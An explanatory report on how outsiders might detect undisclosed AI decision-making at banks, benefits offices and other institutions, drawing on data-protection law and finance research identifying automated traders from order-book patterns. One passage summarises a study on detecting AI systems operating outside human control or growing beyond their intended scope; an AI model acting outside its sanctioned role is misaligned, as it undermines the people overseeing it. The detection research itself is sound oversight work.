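# Detecting Undisclosed AI Decision-Making from an Institution's Behavior

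## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and what outsiders can see

Banks, insurers, welfare agencies, employers and investment funds use artificial intelligence when deciding whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, stop a benefit, reject an applicant or buy a share. In some institutions the AI system only advises staff, and in others it makes the decision. People outside often cannot tell which, because institutions do not always say. Two common justifications for this silence are that people would game a system they understood and that the system is a trade secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law article, argues that both can also mask self-serving behavior. Detecting undisclosed AI decision-making means working out from an institution's visible behavior whether an AI system is making its decisions. Rejected applicants, journalists, researchers, competitors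 and regulators who have not yet opened an inspection might want to do this.

Suppose a benefits office handles claims for housing support and publishes every decision letter without the claimant's name, along with the dates of the claim and the decision. For years, claims took about three weeks. Then, starting one March, most take two days, some letters are dated on a Sunday, and refusals to quite different households contain the same three sentences. The office's website still promises that trained caseworkers decide every claim. An outsider who reads the letters has good grounds to think that something changed that March, but will find it much harder to say what. The office may have hired temporary staff to clear a backlog and given them a template. It may have bought software that checks incomes against a limit, or an AI tool that types up the letter after a caseworker has decided. Or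 it may have let an AI system decide the claims.

### From advice to delegation

The office's use of AI could fall anywhere on a range. At one end, a caseworker reads the claim and decides without AI. Further along, an AI system recommends a refusal, and the caseworker reads the file, considers the recommendation and sometimes goes against it. Next comes rubber-stamping, where a caseworker formally approves each AI output without any real review. At the far end, the system sends the letter and nobody signs anything. In this report, delegation means letting an AI system settle a decision without any person weighing the individual case. Rubber-stamping is therefore a form of delegation, even though the letter has a person's name on it.

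Two tools in California's prisons sit at different points on this range. Both are among the six systems in use listed in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The state had reported none a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). COMPAS scores a prisoner's needs, partly from a 74-question interview, and helps staff choose a rehabilitation program. Staff can override it. The California Static Risk Assessment predicts the chance of a new felony arrest from a fixed list of facts such as age, gender and past convictions. Anyone with the top score of 5 is ineligible for the state's community reentry programs, and the prison department cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who wants to contest a score must go to the county that reported the criminal record. The two tools could look alike to someone who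 sees only that a prisoner did not get a place.

By the regulator's account, Uber's treatment of its drivers is a case from the far end. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and shut them out permanently if the low ratings persisted. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson who said that company policy includes human reviews. The case began with outsiders. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection regulator CNIL, traces it to a collective complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Reaching a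 finding took another six years and a formal investigation.

The middle of the range is harder to divide. Under UK law a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a phrase from *Data protection and privacy*, which is Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what "meaningful" requires. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) gives five criteria. The human reviewer should:

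- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the cases that nobody checks. Almost none of this would show in a decision letter.

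Legal tests also differ on where to draw the line. For the intelligence services, the same Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day has that opportunity, so rubber-stamped decisions would count as automated under the ordinary test but not under this one. In the EU, the company that makes the automated decision may even be different from the one that acts on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

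An institution can also be wrong about whether it has handed a decision to AI. When the ICO looked at recruitment software, most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were making solely automated ones. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, even though a green candidate in the same round may get a careful human reading. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) explains that people defer to a computer's advice because it seems rational and because following it lets them minimize their own responsibility.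 This tendency is usually called automation bias. So the benefits office could sincerely deny that AI makes its decisions and still be wrong, perhaps only about the refusals.

### AI and older software

Software decided cases long before machine learning became common. A rule-based program applies conditions that a person wrote in advance. For example, a household might qualify if its income and savings are both below certain limits. Here, an AI system is one that has learned from past data how to sort cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasts the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which relied on knowledge supplied by human specialists, with machine learning, which finds patterns in examples. Both kinds of system can make decisions with no human involved, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) states that automated decision-making need not involve AI. The ICO does exclude the simplest case,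 in which a shop's payment system rejects a type of card that the shop does not accept, because the shop made the decision and the system only applied it.

It matters to a refused claimant whether the decision came from a written rule or a learned model. Someone chose the rule and can state it, but a model trained on ten years of old refusals may rely on a pattern that nobody chose. Many traces of automation don't show which kind was used. An income calculator and a letter template would be enough to produce two-day turnarounds, Sunday letters and repeated sentences. How outcomes vary with the facts of a claim is a somewhat better clue. A written rule tends to leave a clean cutoff, with everyone above some limit refused. A learned model may weigh many facts at once and leave no cutoff that anyone could put into words, and a language model may word its reasons differently for two identical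 claims. But caseworkers with discretion also produce blurred cutoffs and varied wording, so evidence against a written rule often fits a person as well as it fits an AI.

### What outsiders can observe

A behavioral trace is anything outsiders can observe about decisions: their timing, volume, content, consistency or reaction to events. At the benefits office, an outsider might have these traces:

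- Published decisions, which show whether similar claims get similar outcomes. Consistency should rise if one system decides everything, but it also rises when a new manager enforces the handbook.
- Time stamps. These give the wait between claim and letter, and the days on which the office works. They do not give the time anyone spent reading: a two-day wait can contain an hour with the file or none.
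- Volumes and staffing figures. If ten caseworkers issue 4,000 decisions in a working week, each decision gets less than six minutes on average. That is a real limit on human attention, though it leaves open what filled the gap.
- The reasons in the letters, whose phrasing may suggest machine-written text. An office that uses AI only for drafting would produce the same phrasing.
- Reactions to events. Decisions might shift within minutes of a change in the benefit rules, or stop while an AI supplier's service is down. Checking for such a change in behavior is an outage test.
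- Replies to test cases, such as two claims that differ in a single detail, or a document with a planted signal, a hidden marker that shows up in the output if an AI processed it. Here the outsider has to act, and false claims for benefits may be a crime.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rated such traces for a related problem, detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, including systems that an institution legitimately installed. They drew twelve observable traces from the literature and 14 expert interviews, and graded each for feasibility and detection value. Activity too fast for a human to sustain received the lowest grade for value because it is easy to mimic. Peculiarities of output, such as doing far more than a task requires, received a high grade. The grades are expert judgments, and the team describes its frameworks as exploratory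 and unvalidated. But the doubt about timing also applies to the benefits office, where software could easily hold a finished letter for ten days.

An auditor with access to internal logs may be able to see what the system recommended before anyone touched the case, whether the caseworker opened the claimant's documents, how long the file stayed on the screen and how often staff departed from the recommendation. An outsider sees only the final decision, in which the system's and the person's contributions are already mixed. Bollinger and colleagues similarly hold that only someone inside the institution can tell whether a system's recommendations have drifted from what its operators intended, or whether its role has grown beyond its original scope. Outside monitoring can find patterns that justify a closer look.

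### Measuring mistakes

A method for detecting delegation will make mistakes, and there are several ways to count them. Suppose someone tests 100 benefits offices, 20 of which delegate decisions to AI.

| | Test flags the office | Test does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office delegates | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Office does not delegate | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of tested institutions that delegate, here 20 of 100. Sensitivity is the share of delegating institutions that the test flags, 16 of 20. The false-positive rate is the share of non-delegating institutions that the test flags, 8 of 80. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged institutions that delegate, 16 of 24. People easily confuse the last two, but the 8 wrongly flagged institutions make up a tenth of all non-delegating institutions and a third of all flagged ones. A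 newspaper deciding whether to name a flagged institution would want to know the positive predictive value.

Nobody can fill in the table without ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which offices used automation. An outsider who runs the test on real offices sees only the totals in the bottom row, 24 offices flagged and 76 not flagged. Splitting those totals between the two rows above requires a confession, a leak, a court case or an inspection, and such labels are scarce for benefits offices, lenders and insurers.

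### Why financial markets are the place to start

Markets provide more data. Electronic exchanges record orders, cancellations and trades with precise time stamps, and one busy participant can take more actions in a day than a benefits office does in years. A researcher can therefore study fine patterns, such as how soon an order follows a price change, that would not be detectable in a few hundred letters. Bollinger and colleagues also count trading records among the sources with decades of history, long enough to provide a baseline against which a shift caused by AI would stand out.

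The bigger advantage is that a few market datasets have true labels showing which participants are automated traders, meaning that a program places their orders. Researchers can use these labels to test a method for spotting automated traders and count its errors. Much of this work concerns high-frequency traders (HFTs), automated traders that trade for their own account at very high speed. Where labels are missing, researchers use a proxy, a measure computed from public data in place of something they can't observe, such as the amount of HFT activity.

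The lessons apply only in part. A label of this kind shows only that a program placed the orders, and that program may follow hand-written rules without AI. High-frequency trading also depends on speed, so a firm that slowed down to look human would lose its business, while the benefits office could slow down and lose very little.

### Four views of what outsiders can learn

Few people have argued about institutional delegation in these terms. The four views below are mostly inferred from what researchers, regulators and campaigners do, and people whose work fits one of the views might not endorse it. The views differ on how often an accusation would be wrong, and on whether any trace can distinguish an AI that decided from one that advised.

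The most optimistic view is that, given enough data, outsiders can detect an institution's delegation to AI from its pattern of actions, much as they can identify an automated trader from its order patterns. A more cautious view is that behavioral traces can show how common AI use is across a whole sector but cannot support an accusation against any one institution in it. Others would say that passive observation is the wrong method, and that outsiders must plant a test whose result depends on whether an AI handled the material. The most skeptical view is that only records and legal disclosure duties can settle who made a decision, because that is a fact about the institution's internal workings.

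## The case that behavior is enough, from the identification of automated traders

The optimistic view starts from the fact that a program, unlike a person, can watch hundreds of prices at once, react to a change within milliseconds and repeat the reaction all day at almost no cost. A firm that makes its money from those abilities has to use them, and their use is visible in the exchange's records. The finance researchers who study these records mostly want to know whether fast trading helps or harms markets, and they have not argued that their methods would work on a lender or a benefits office.

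### What machines leave in an order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A typical entry is a limit order, which gives a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the best ask, and depth is the number of shares waiting at a given price. Traders can submit, revise or cancel orders, and the exchange stores each action as a time-stamped message. Public data often include these messages, or at least the changes in the best prices, but not the traders' names.

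Researchers therefore count things that machines do more than people. Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual (2022), in *Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data*, tested nine such proxies. Five of them carry most of the argument:

- Message traffic is the number of messages of all kinds in, say, a minute. Programs send far more because an extra message takes them almost no effort.
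- Cancellations matter because old prices are dangerous. If a trader offers shares at 100 and news then makes them worth 101, somebody will buy at the old price unless the trader withdraws the offer first. Fast traders can withdraw in time, so they cancel often.
- Fleeting orders are orders that a trader cancels or revises within 100 milliseconds of submitting them. The finance researchers Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar introduced the measure in 2002 with a limit of two seconds. As trading technology sped up, later researchers shortened it.
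- Speed of response is the number of reactions within 100 milliseconds of an improvement in the best bid or ask. A reaction may be a new order, a cancellation, a more aggressive revision or a trade at the improved price.
- Strategic runs are chains of linked messages, in which a trader keeps moving what is effectively a single order.

The other four are closely related: cancellations plus revisions, changes in the best prices or their depth, jitter in the midpoint between the best bid and best ask, and orders that must trade immediately or lapse.

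Strategic runs are the most useful of the nine. Hasbrouck and Saar designed the rule for finding them in 2013 for Nasdaq data. A run begins with a limit order that its owner later cancels. If an order of the same size and direction arrives within 100 milliseconds of the cancellation, the rule links the two, on the assumption that the same trader sent both. The run continues until an order trades in full or no matching order arrives in time. Indian traders tend to revise orders instead of replacing them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also linked successive revisions of one order if they came less than 500 milliseconds apart on average and never increased the order's size. They counted a run only if it had at least ten messages.

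Here is an invented example. The times are in seconds after 10:15, and every order is to buy 200 shares.

| Message | Time | Order | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | A | Submit at 949.50 |
| 2 | 0.120 | A | Revise to 949.55 |
| 3 | 0.310 | A | Revise to 949.60 |
| 4 | 0.450 | A | Cancel |
| 5 | 0.480 | B | Submit at 949.65 |
| 6 | 0.700 | B | Revise to 949.70 |
| 7 | 0.910 | B | Revise to 949.65 |
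| 8 | 1.130 | B | Cancel |
| 9 | 1.175 | C | Submit at 949.60 |
| 10 | 1.400 | C | Revise to 949.65 |
| 11 | 1.620 | C | Cancel |

Order B arrives 30 milliseconds after the cancellation of order A, and order C arrives 45 milliseconds after the cancellation of order B, so the rule links all three. Within each order the messages are 150 to 225 milliseconds apart on average, well under the limit. Another order to buy 200 shares arriving at 1.800 seconds would come 180 milliseconds after the last cancellation, too late to be linked, so the chain would end. The eleven messages count as one strategic run, in which somebody followed the price up and down for 1.6 seconds without buying a share. A person at a keyboard might manage any one of these moves but not all eleven. The links are still guesses, because the order book does not show that one trader owned A, B and C. Two unrelated traders could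 produce one match by accident, but the ten-message minimum makes a wholly accidental run less likely.

### A test against Indian labels

Chakrabarty and colleagues could check the proxies because the National Stock Exchange of India flags every order that comes through its algorithmic order system and records whether the order is for the trading firm itself or for a client. They counted algorithmic orders for a firm's own account as HFT, algorithmic orders for clients as agency algorithms, and all other orders as non-algorithmic. The sample covered the 50 stocks in India's main share index from May to July 2015. Its advantage is that the labels come from how an order entered the exchange. According to the team, the labels in better-known datasets from Nasdaq, Paris and Canada are based on signs such as heavy cancelling or fast responses, which are what the proxies measure.

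The table gives averages for one stock in one minute. The team counted messages and cancellations only for orders within ten price steps of the best bid or ask.

| Proxy | HFTs | Agency algorithms | Non-algorithmic traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 654.08 | 204.12 | 55.76 |
| Cancellations | 16.51 | 17.27 | 2.10 |
| Fleeting orders | 82.24 | 26.89 | 6.46 |
| Fast responses | 38.27 | 11.93 | 0.55 |
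| Strategic runs | 10.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of algorithm stand out from the non-algorithmic traders on every row. Telling the two kinds apart is harder, and cancellations do not help, probably because of how the exchange charges firms that keep their computers next to its own. These firms pay by the number of messages they send. A revision counts as one message, but cancelling and resubmitting counts as two, so traders in these stocks revised about 17 times for every cancellation. American traders cancel much more, so a sign of automation in one market can be missing in another because of a fee.

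Even these labels may be imperfect. Hardly anyone can revise an order by hand within a tenth of a second, yet traders labeled non-algorithmic produced more than six fleeting orders a minute in each stock. Some of these traders may have used software outside the exchange's algorithmic system.

For the main test, the team computed each proxy twice, once from the HFTs' own messages, which gave the true value, and once from everybody's messages, which are all an outsider would have. They removed the regular daily rhythm of trading and then checked whether the two series rose and fell together in windows from 30 seconds to 25 minutes. Rank correlations ran from 68%, for the jitter of the midpoint, to 98%, for strategic runs. Ordinary correlations ran from 74% to 99%. The proxies also moved in the right direction when HFTs were unusually active or quiet. The team concluded, without qualification,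 that the proxies measure true HFT activity "very well."

Part of that success comes from arithmetic, however. HFTs sent 83% of all messages in these stocks, so their messages make up most of the total used as a proxy for them. Suppose that the HFTs' message count has four times the standard deviation of everyone else's, and that the two counts are uncorrelated. The correlation between the HFTs' count and the total would then be 4/√(4² + 1²), or about 97%. The team found the same correlation for message traffic, but this example produces it just by adding the two counts, without any way to tell one trader's messages from another's. In a market where few traders used machines, the same total would mostly track human traders' activity.

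A further analysis partly deals with this problem. For each proxy, the team removed the part of HFT activity that moved together with the activity of the other two groups, then measured how much of the remainder the proxy could explain. Strategic runs explained 79% of it in 30-second windows. The next best proxy, cancellations plus revisions, explained 48%, and message traffic explained 34%. In the same test on the other groups, strategic runs explained only 1% of what was distinctive about agency algorithms and almost nothing about non-algorithmic traders. The reason may be that HFTs, going by the averages in the table, sent about three times as many messages as agency algorithms but made about twenty times as many strategic runs. By those averages, roughly 95 of every 100 runs came from HFTs, compared with 72 of every 100 messages.

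This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the optimistic view. Any trader might cancel an order or react quickly once, but a long chain of fast, consistent reactions is much harder to explain without a particular kind of program. The Indian labels confirm that such a program is usually responsible.

### Letting a model find the pattern

None of the nine proxies can separate HFTs that post offers and wait (supplying liquidity) from HFTs that accept other people's offers (demanding it). *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so with a model whose formula is fitted to data rather than chosen in advance. It uses Nasdaq's private records for 120 stocks in 2009, which show whether an HFT was on either side of each trade. In an average stock on an average day, HFTs accepted an offer in 33% of trading volume and had their own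 offer accepted in 25%. The model was trained to predict these two shares from 24 public measures of volume, trading costs, depth, volatility and the like.

The model averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown with partly random thresholds. A tree sorts days of trading in a stock by simple thresholds, such as whether the number of trades exceeded a certain level and then whether depth was low, and predicts the average HFT share of each resulting group. The number of trades predicted HFT activity in general. Deep order books predicted activity by HFTs that post offers, while orders that sweep several exchanges at once predicted activity by HFTs that accept offers.

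The model explained 82% of the variation in HFT shares at Nasdaq on data held out from training. A separate model for Euronext Paris explained 72%. The held-out data were random days, so the Nasdaq model had usually been trained on the same stock on other days and could do well by learning which stocks HFTs favor. A stricter test trained the model on the first half of 2009 and used it to predict the second half. The model beat five conventional proxies on this test, including at tracking changes within a single stock. The proxies were better at ranking stocks than at tracking changes.

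The Paris data allowed a longer test, because the French regulator's HFT labels run until 2017. Ibikunle and colleagues trained a model on 2009 data from Paris and used it, unchanged, to predict HFT activity in 2010 and 2017. It did no worse after eight years than after one, and the link between predicted and actual activity was statistically significant in both years. But the link was very weak once the team set aside lasting differences between stocks and daily swings that affected the whole market, with the predictions explaining between 0.07% and 0.34% of the remaining variation. The team did not try the Nasdaq model in Paris. Their evidence that the method carries over between markets is that volume and depth were the most informative inputs in both.

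The gap between 72% and 0.34% matters to anyone applying such methods to institutions. A similar model of insurers might learn that large firms with many small claims tend to automate, and so score well across the industry. It could still be nearly useless for detecting that a particular insurer had switched to AI.

The team had no labels for American stocks after 2009, so they looked for events that should matter only to fast traders. In July 2017 the Amex exchange introduced a round-trip delay of 700 microseconds. The model's estimates of HFT activity in Amex stocks fell, relative to stocks on other exchanges, by 2.8% for HFTs that accept offers and 4.6% for HFTs that post them. When Nasdaq sped up a data feed from three milliseconds to one in October 2011, the estimates rose by 0.7% and 1.1% respectively. Most human traders would not notice either change. An outsider without labels could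 use the same approach, but the effects were small, and the team found them by averaging over many stocks.

### How much the definition decides

Counting mistakes in identifying high-frequency traders (HFTs) requires a definition of an HFT. In 2014 the EU markets regulator ESMA published two estimates of HFT activity based on the same trades, from 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013. One method counted all trading by firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. The other classified each firm's trading in each stock by how long its orders lasted, regardless of the type of firm. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014) gives the HFT share of value traded as 24% by the first method, a lower bound, and 43% by the second, an upper bound. The HFT share of orders was 58% by the first method and 76% by the second.

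Investment banks account for most of the difference. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains that counting by type of firm leaves them out, because they may trade at high frequency in one stock and not in another. In the breakdown in ESMA's *High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014), the 43% counted by order lifetime consists of 19 points from HFT firms, 22 from investment banks and 2 from others. So about 5 of the 24 points counted by type of firm are not counted by order lifetime. Together, the two methods label 48% of trading as HFT, but they agree on only 19 of those 48 points. An outsider's test that matched one definition perfectly would therefore make many errors when judged by the other.

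Critics took this as a reason to doubt the whole exercise. WatersTechnology quotes Christian Voigt, an adviser at the software firm Fidessa, who asked whether the results were "being driven by the underlying assumptions". Doubting the whole exercise seems too strong, since both methods find a great deal of fast trading. But an error rate for HFT detection always depends on how HFT is defined. A test for delegation to AI would have the same difficulty, because an institution may use AI heavily for one kind of decision and never for another.

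### From busy minutes to a named trader

The evidence so far concerns activity in a stock over some period. A correlation of 97% means the proxy is high in the minutes when HFTs are busy. It is not a false-positive rate, because nobody used the proxy to classify individual traders. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not have done so, because their data label each message but do not identify accounts.

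On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) used regulators' confidential records from a market in stock index futures to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six groups: high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, fundamental buyers, fundamental sellers, opportunistic traders and small traders. Andrei Kirilenko was then chief economist of the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The paper sorted accounts by how much they traded and by the position they built up relative to that trading. An account that buys and sells enormous amounts while holding very little at any time, and almost nothing at the end of the day, is behaving like a high-speed middleman. According to WatersTechnology's *Can High Frequency Trading Be Defined?*, only 16 of the accounts qualified as high-frequency.

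That is about one account in a thousand, so the rule was selective. The group also seems to have been real. In the later version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the most active of these middlemen kept the same trading pattern when prices collapsed. But the researchers classified accounts as HFTs by how they traded and had no independent list of HFTs to check the results against, so the error rate is unknown. They also used a regulator's records, which the public could not have obtained.

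French data come closer to a proper test. Goudarzi and Bazzana (2023), in *Identification of high-frequency trading*, trained a model to label single orders as high-frequency trading (HFT) or not. They used more than 9 million orders in 307 securities on the Paris exchange on May 4, 2017. The model used 16 features of each order, including its price, size, lifetime and what happened to it, to produce a fuzzy-logic score between "certainly not HFT" and "certainly HFT". They labeled an order HFT if its score was past the halfway point. They compared several versions of the model and chose the one that wrongly flagged the fewest non-HFT orders while catching almost all HFT orders. They also repeated the exercise with a model trained on data from January 2, 2017.

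| Training day | Test orders | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4 | Held-out orders from the same day | 99.6% | 26% |
| May 4 | Five days in January | 98.8–99.4% | 28–36% |
| January 2 | Held-out orders from the same day | 95.7% | 10% |
| January 2 | Five other days | 94.9–95.7% | 8–13% |

The paper attributes the many false positives to HFTs resembling one another while everyone else trades in many different ways. The false-positive rate also depended heavily on which day's data was used for training, and an outsider with a single labeled sample would not discover this. One rejected version did even worse, catching more than 99.9% of HFT orders on January 2 but wrongly flagging 91% of other orders.

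The paper also reports that 98% to 99% of the orders the model flagged were HFT orders. But about 97% of all orders in the May sample came from HFTs, so a rule that flagged every order would have been right almost as often. The figure could not carry over to a setting where automation is rare.

Some of the model's accuracy has little to do with behavior. One of its most important features was whether the security belonged to a group of easily traded shares, which accounted for almost all HFT orders (99.6%) but only 45% of other orders. The model is therefore more likely to mistake an ordinary investor's order for HFT when it is for one of these shares. For the smallest companies, where the model had few orders to learn from, its accuracy fell from 99% to 85%.

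The labels are partly circular as well. The French regulator calls a trader an HFT if it meets either of two conditions over a year:

- it cancelled at least 100,000 orders, and those orders lasted less time than the average order;
- it cancelled at least 500,000 orders within a tenth of a second, and the quickest 1% of them lasted less than half a millisecond.

Goudarzi and Bazzana's model uses the lifetime of an order and whether it ended in cancellation, so it partly recovers the rule that produced the labels. The Paris test by Ibikunle and colleagues relied on the same labels. Matching the regulator's labels without seeing a trader's yearly record is an achievement, but it is not independent proof that a machine was trading.

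*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated market, so each trader's true type is known. The market had 1,590 traders of 15 types, which fall into five families: market makers who post offers on both sides, large traders who split an order into pieces, chartists who follow or bet against recent price trends, fundamentalists who compare the price with an estimate of true value, and noise traders who act at random. A classifier trained on labeled examples identified the correct type for 99% of traders using 18 features of behavior, and for 85% using only nine standard features, such as how often a trader cancels orders and how large its orders are.

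In a harder version, the team mixed the actions of two noise traders into those of every other trader, and accuracy with nine features dropped to 57% or 58%. Most of the drop came from no longer having noise traders to classify, rather than from the added noise. Noise traders had been two thirds of the market and were easy to recognize. Going by the results for each type, accuracy on the other traders was already about 59% before any mixing, even though overall accuracy was 85%.

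A researcher with no labels must group similar traders and hope that the groups are meaningful. When Wilinski and colleagues tried this with all 18 features, accuracy was 94% with nine groups but 75% with 15, the true number of types. In a real market, nobody would have the labels needed to discover that using the true number gave a worse result.

Market makers were easy to recognize in every version because their routine of cancelling and reposting offers is distinctive. Fundamentalists were by far the hardest. With the nine standard features, one of the two main classifiers recognized none of them and the other recognized between 7% and 20% of each type. These traders act on information that does not appear in the order book, as do loan officers, claims handlers and fund managers. Every trader in the simulation is a program, including those that imitate irrational people, so the study shows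 only that behavior can reveal a strategy. Inferring automation from a strategy also requires knowing that no person could carry it out by hand, as is the case with strategic runs.

One of the oldest of these tests is also the hardest, and the closest to identifying one particular program among many. In *Extracting information from the signature of a financial data stream*, Gyurkó, Lyons and colleagues (2014) studied a trading team that chose at random between two programs for each large order in London stock index futures. The random choice makes the labels unusually good, because nothing else should differ between the two sets of orders. The researchers knew when each large order started and finished, but otherwise used only market-wide prices, depth and volume. They summarized these data as numbers describing how the three moved together over time. On new orders, they typically identified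 the right program 64% of the time for purchases and 58% for sales, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the labels at random, 95% of the attempts scored below about 57%, so the programs left a real but faint trace, and the result for sales was only just above that threshold. Accuracy on the training orders had been above 79% for both purchases and sales, which shows how misleading a detector's accuracy can be until it is tested on new cases. Faint traces are to be expected, because programs like these are designed to trade without moving the market.

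Defenders of the optimistic view can fairly reply that Gyurkó and colleagues had to look for one trader's influence in a stream of everybody's orders, while a benefits office or an insurer puts its name on each decision, so an outsider knows which institution acted. The flash-crash researchers also knew which account had acted, and they needed only two simple facts about each account to pick out a small, consistent group. But the strongest signals in this research, especially strategic runs, depend on speed. Lenders, insurers and most investment funds have no need to hurry, so detecting automated decisions there requires some other sign that a machine made them.

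## The same case for slower decisions, from pricing and fund holdings

An online shop may change a price a few times a week, and American investment funds report their shareholdings once a quarter. At that pace, nobody can identify a program by how fast it reacts. Researchers have instead looked for sellers whose prices follow a simple rule, firms whose habits all changed at about the same time, and investors whose trades resemble the output of an AI model. No exchange had labeled the programs for them, so they had to check their results in other ways, some much better than others.

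### Matching a seller to a rule

Amazon sells goods itself and lets other merchants sell on its site, so one product may have many competing offers. Several companies sell these merchants repricing software, which can, for example, keep a price equal to the lowest competing one. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson tried to identify the sellers who used such software. They recorded prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over twelve weeks in 2014 and six weeks in 2015.

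The researchers had good reason not to check prices more often. In a trial with five products, they checked every minute, and 40% of the changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these fast changes probably weren't pricing decisions, because an old price would briefly reappear until an update had reached all of Amazon's computers. Amazon also told sellers to update prices no more than once every 20 minutes.

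The team compared each seller's price for a product with three targets: the lowest price from any other seller, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own price. They chose these after looking at what popular repricing software offers. Their yardstick was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two series are high at the same times and low at the same times. It ignores the size of the gap, so a seller who always charges 15% more than Amazon gets a perfect score of 1, and so does one who matches Amazon exactly. The team flagged a seller who met three conditions on at least one product:

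- the correlation with a target was at least 0.7;
- the p-value, which is the probability of so strong a correlation between unrelated series, was at most 0.05;
- the seller changed the price at least 20 times.

| Target price | Sellers flagged, at least 10 changes | Sellers flagged, at least 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 726 | 426 |
| Second-lowest | 721 | 425 |
| Amazon's | 297 | 176 |
| Any of the three | 918 | 543 |

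The 543 sellers were 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those who changed some price at least 20 times.

Chen and colleagues say they had no ground truth, so they could only compare the flagged sellers with the rest. Flagged sellers offered fewer products, kept each one on sale for longer (a median of 30 days against 15) and had far more customer feedback. The same would be true of a busy professional who sets prices by hand. A better check is the gap between a seller's price and the price it tracks. Some of the sellers who tracked Amazon's price stayed 15% to 30% above it, and Amazon takes a commission of about 15% in most product categories. The detection method ignored the size of the gap, so its agreement with the commission is independent evidence that these sellers used a formula.

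Whether a program applied the formula is less certain. Twenty changes in twelve weeks is about one every four days, which a person could easily make by hand. The p-value doesn't help much, because its usual calculation treats every 25-minute snapshot as an independent observation, although most only repeat the previous price. As a result, almost any visible resemblance will count as statistically significant. Two sellers with the same wholesaler may also raise prices together without tracking each other. The most convincing cases are the sellers who changed prices dozens of times a day across many products, but a seller could make the list with much less activity.

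In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay relied only on the timing of price changes. Of the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines, they found that two changed prices hourly, one daily and two weekly. Hourly changes are hard to explain without a program, but weekly changes could come from either a program or a manager updating prices every Monday.

Matching prices to a rule works on Amazon because an outsider can guess the rule from the software companies' advertising and see every price the rule uses. The same test might work on a lender that sets its interest rates from a published benchmark. But people write rules such as "match the lowest price", so even a correct match would be evidence of older software rather than AI.

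### Dating a change at the petrol pump

Outsiders who cannot guess the rule may still notice when an institution adopted it. German law requires petrol stations to report their prices, and a public database records them minute by minute. In 2017 the German trade press reported that a Danish company, a2i Systems, had begun offering stations pricing software based on neural networks. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tried to identify them from structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the statistical pattern of a series.

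They reduced each station's behavior to three weekly markers: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the average change was, and how long it took to respond to a rival's change. A station with the new software should change its price more often and by smaller amounts, and should respond to rivals faster. The third marker exists only for stations with a rival within a kilometer.

A break is easy to test for when the date is known. One compares the average before and after. Here the date was unknown, so the team used the Quandt likelihood-ratio test, which tries every date in turn. For each candidate week τ, it fits the equation

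yₜ = α + βDₜ(τ) + γXₜ + εₜ

where yₜ is the marker in week t, Xₜ is the price of crude oil, and Dₜ(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on. The coefficient β is the size of the jump. Each candidate week gives an F-statistic, which is large when allowing for a jump makes the equation fit much better. The week with the largest F-statistic is the "best candidate" for the break. Taking the largest of many tries makes an impressive number more likely by luck, so the bar has to be higher. With a known date, an F-statistic of about 3.9 would be significant at the 5% level, and the search requires 8.68.

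The data ran from 2016 to 2018. As is standard, the team did not look for a break in the first or last 15% of the period, where there would be too little data on one side of it. That left about 109 candidate weeks, from June 2016 to July 2018.

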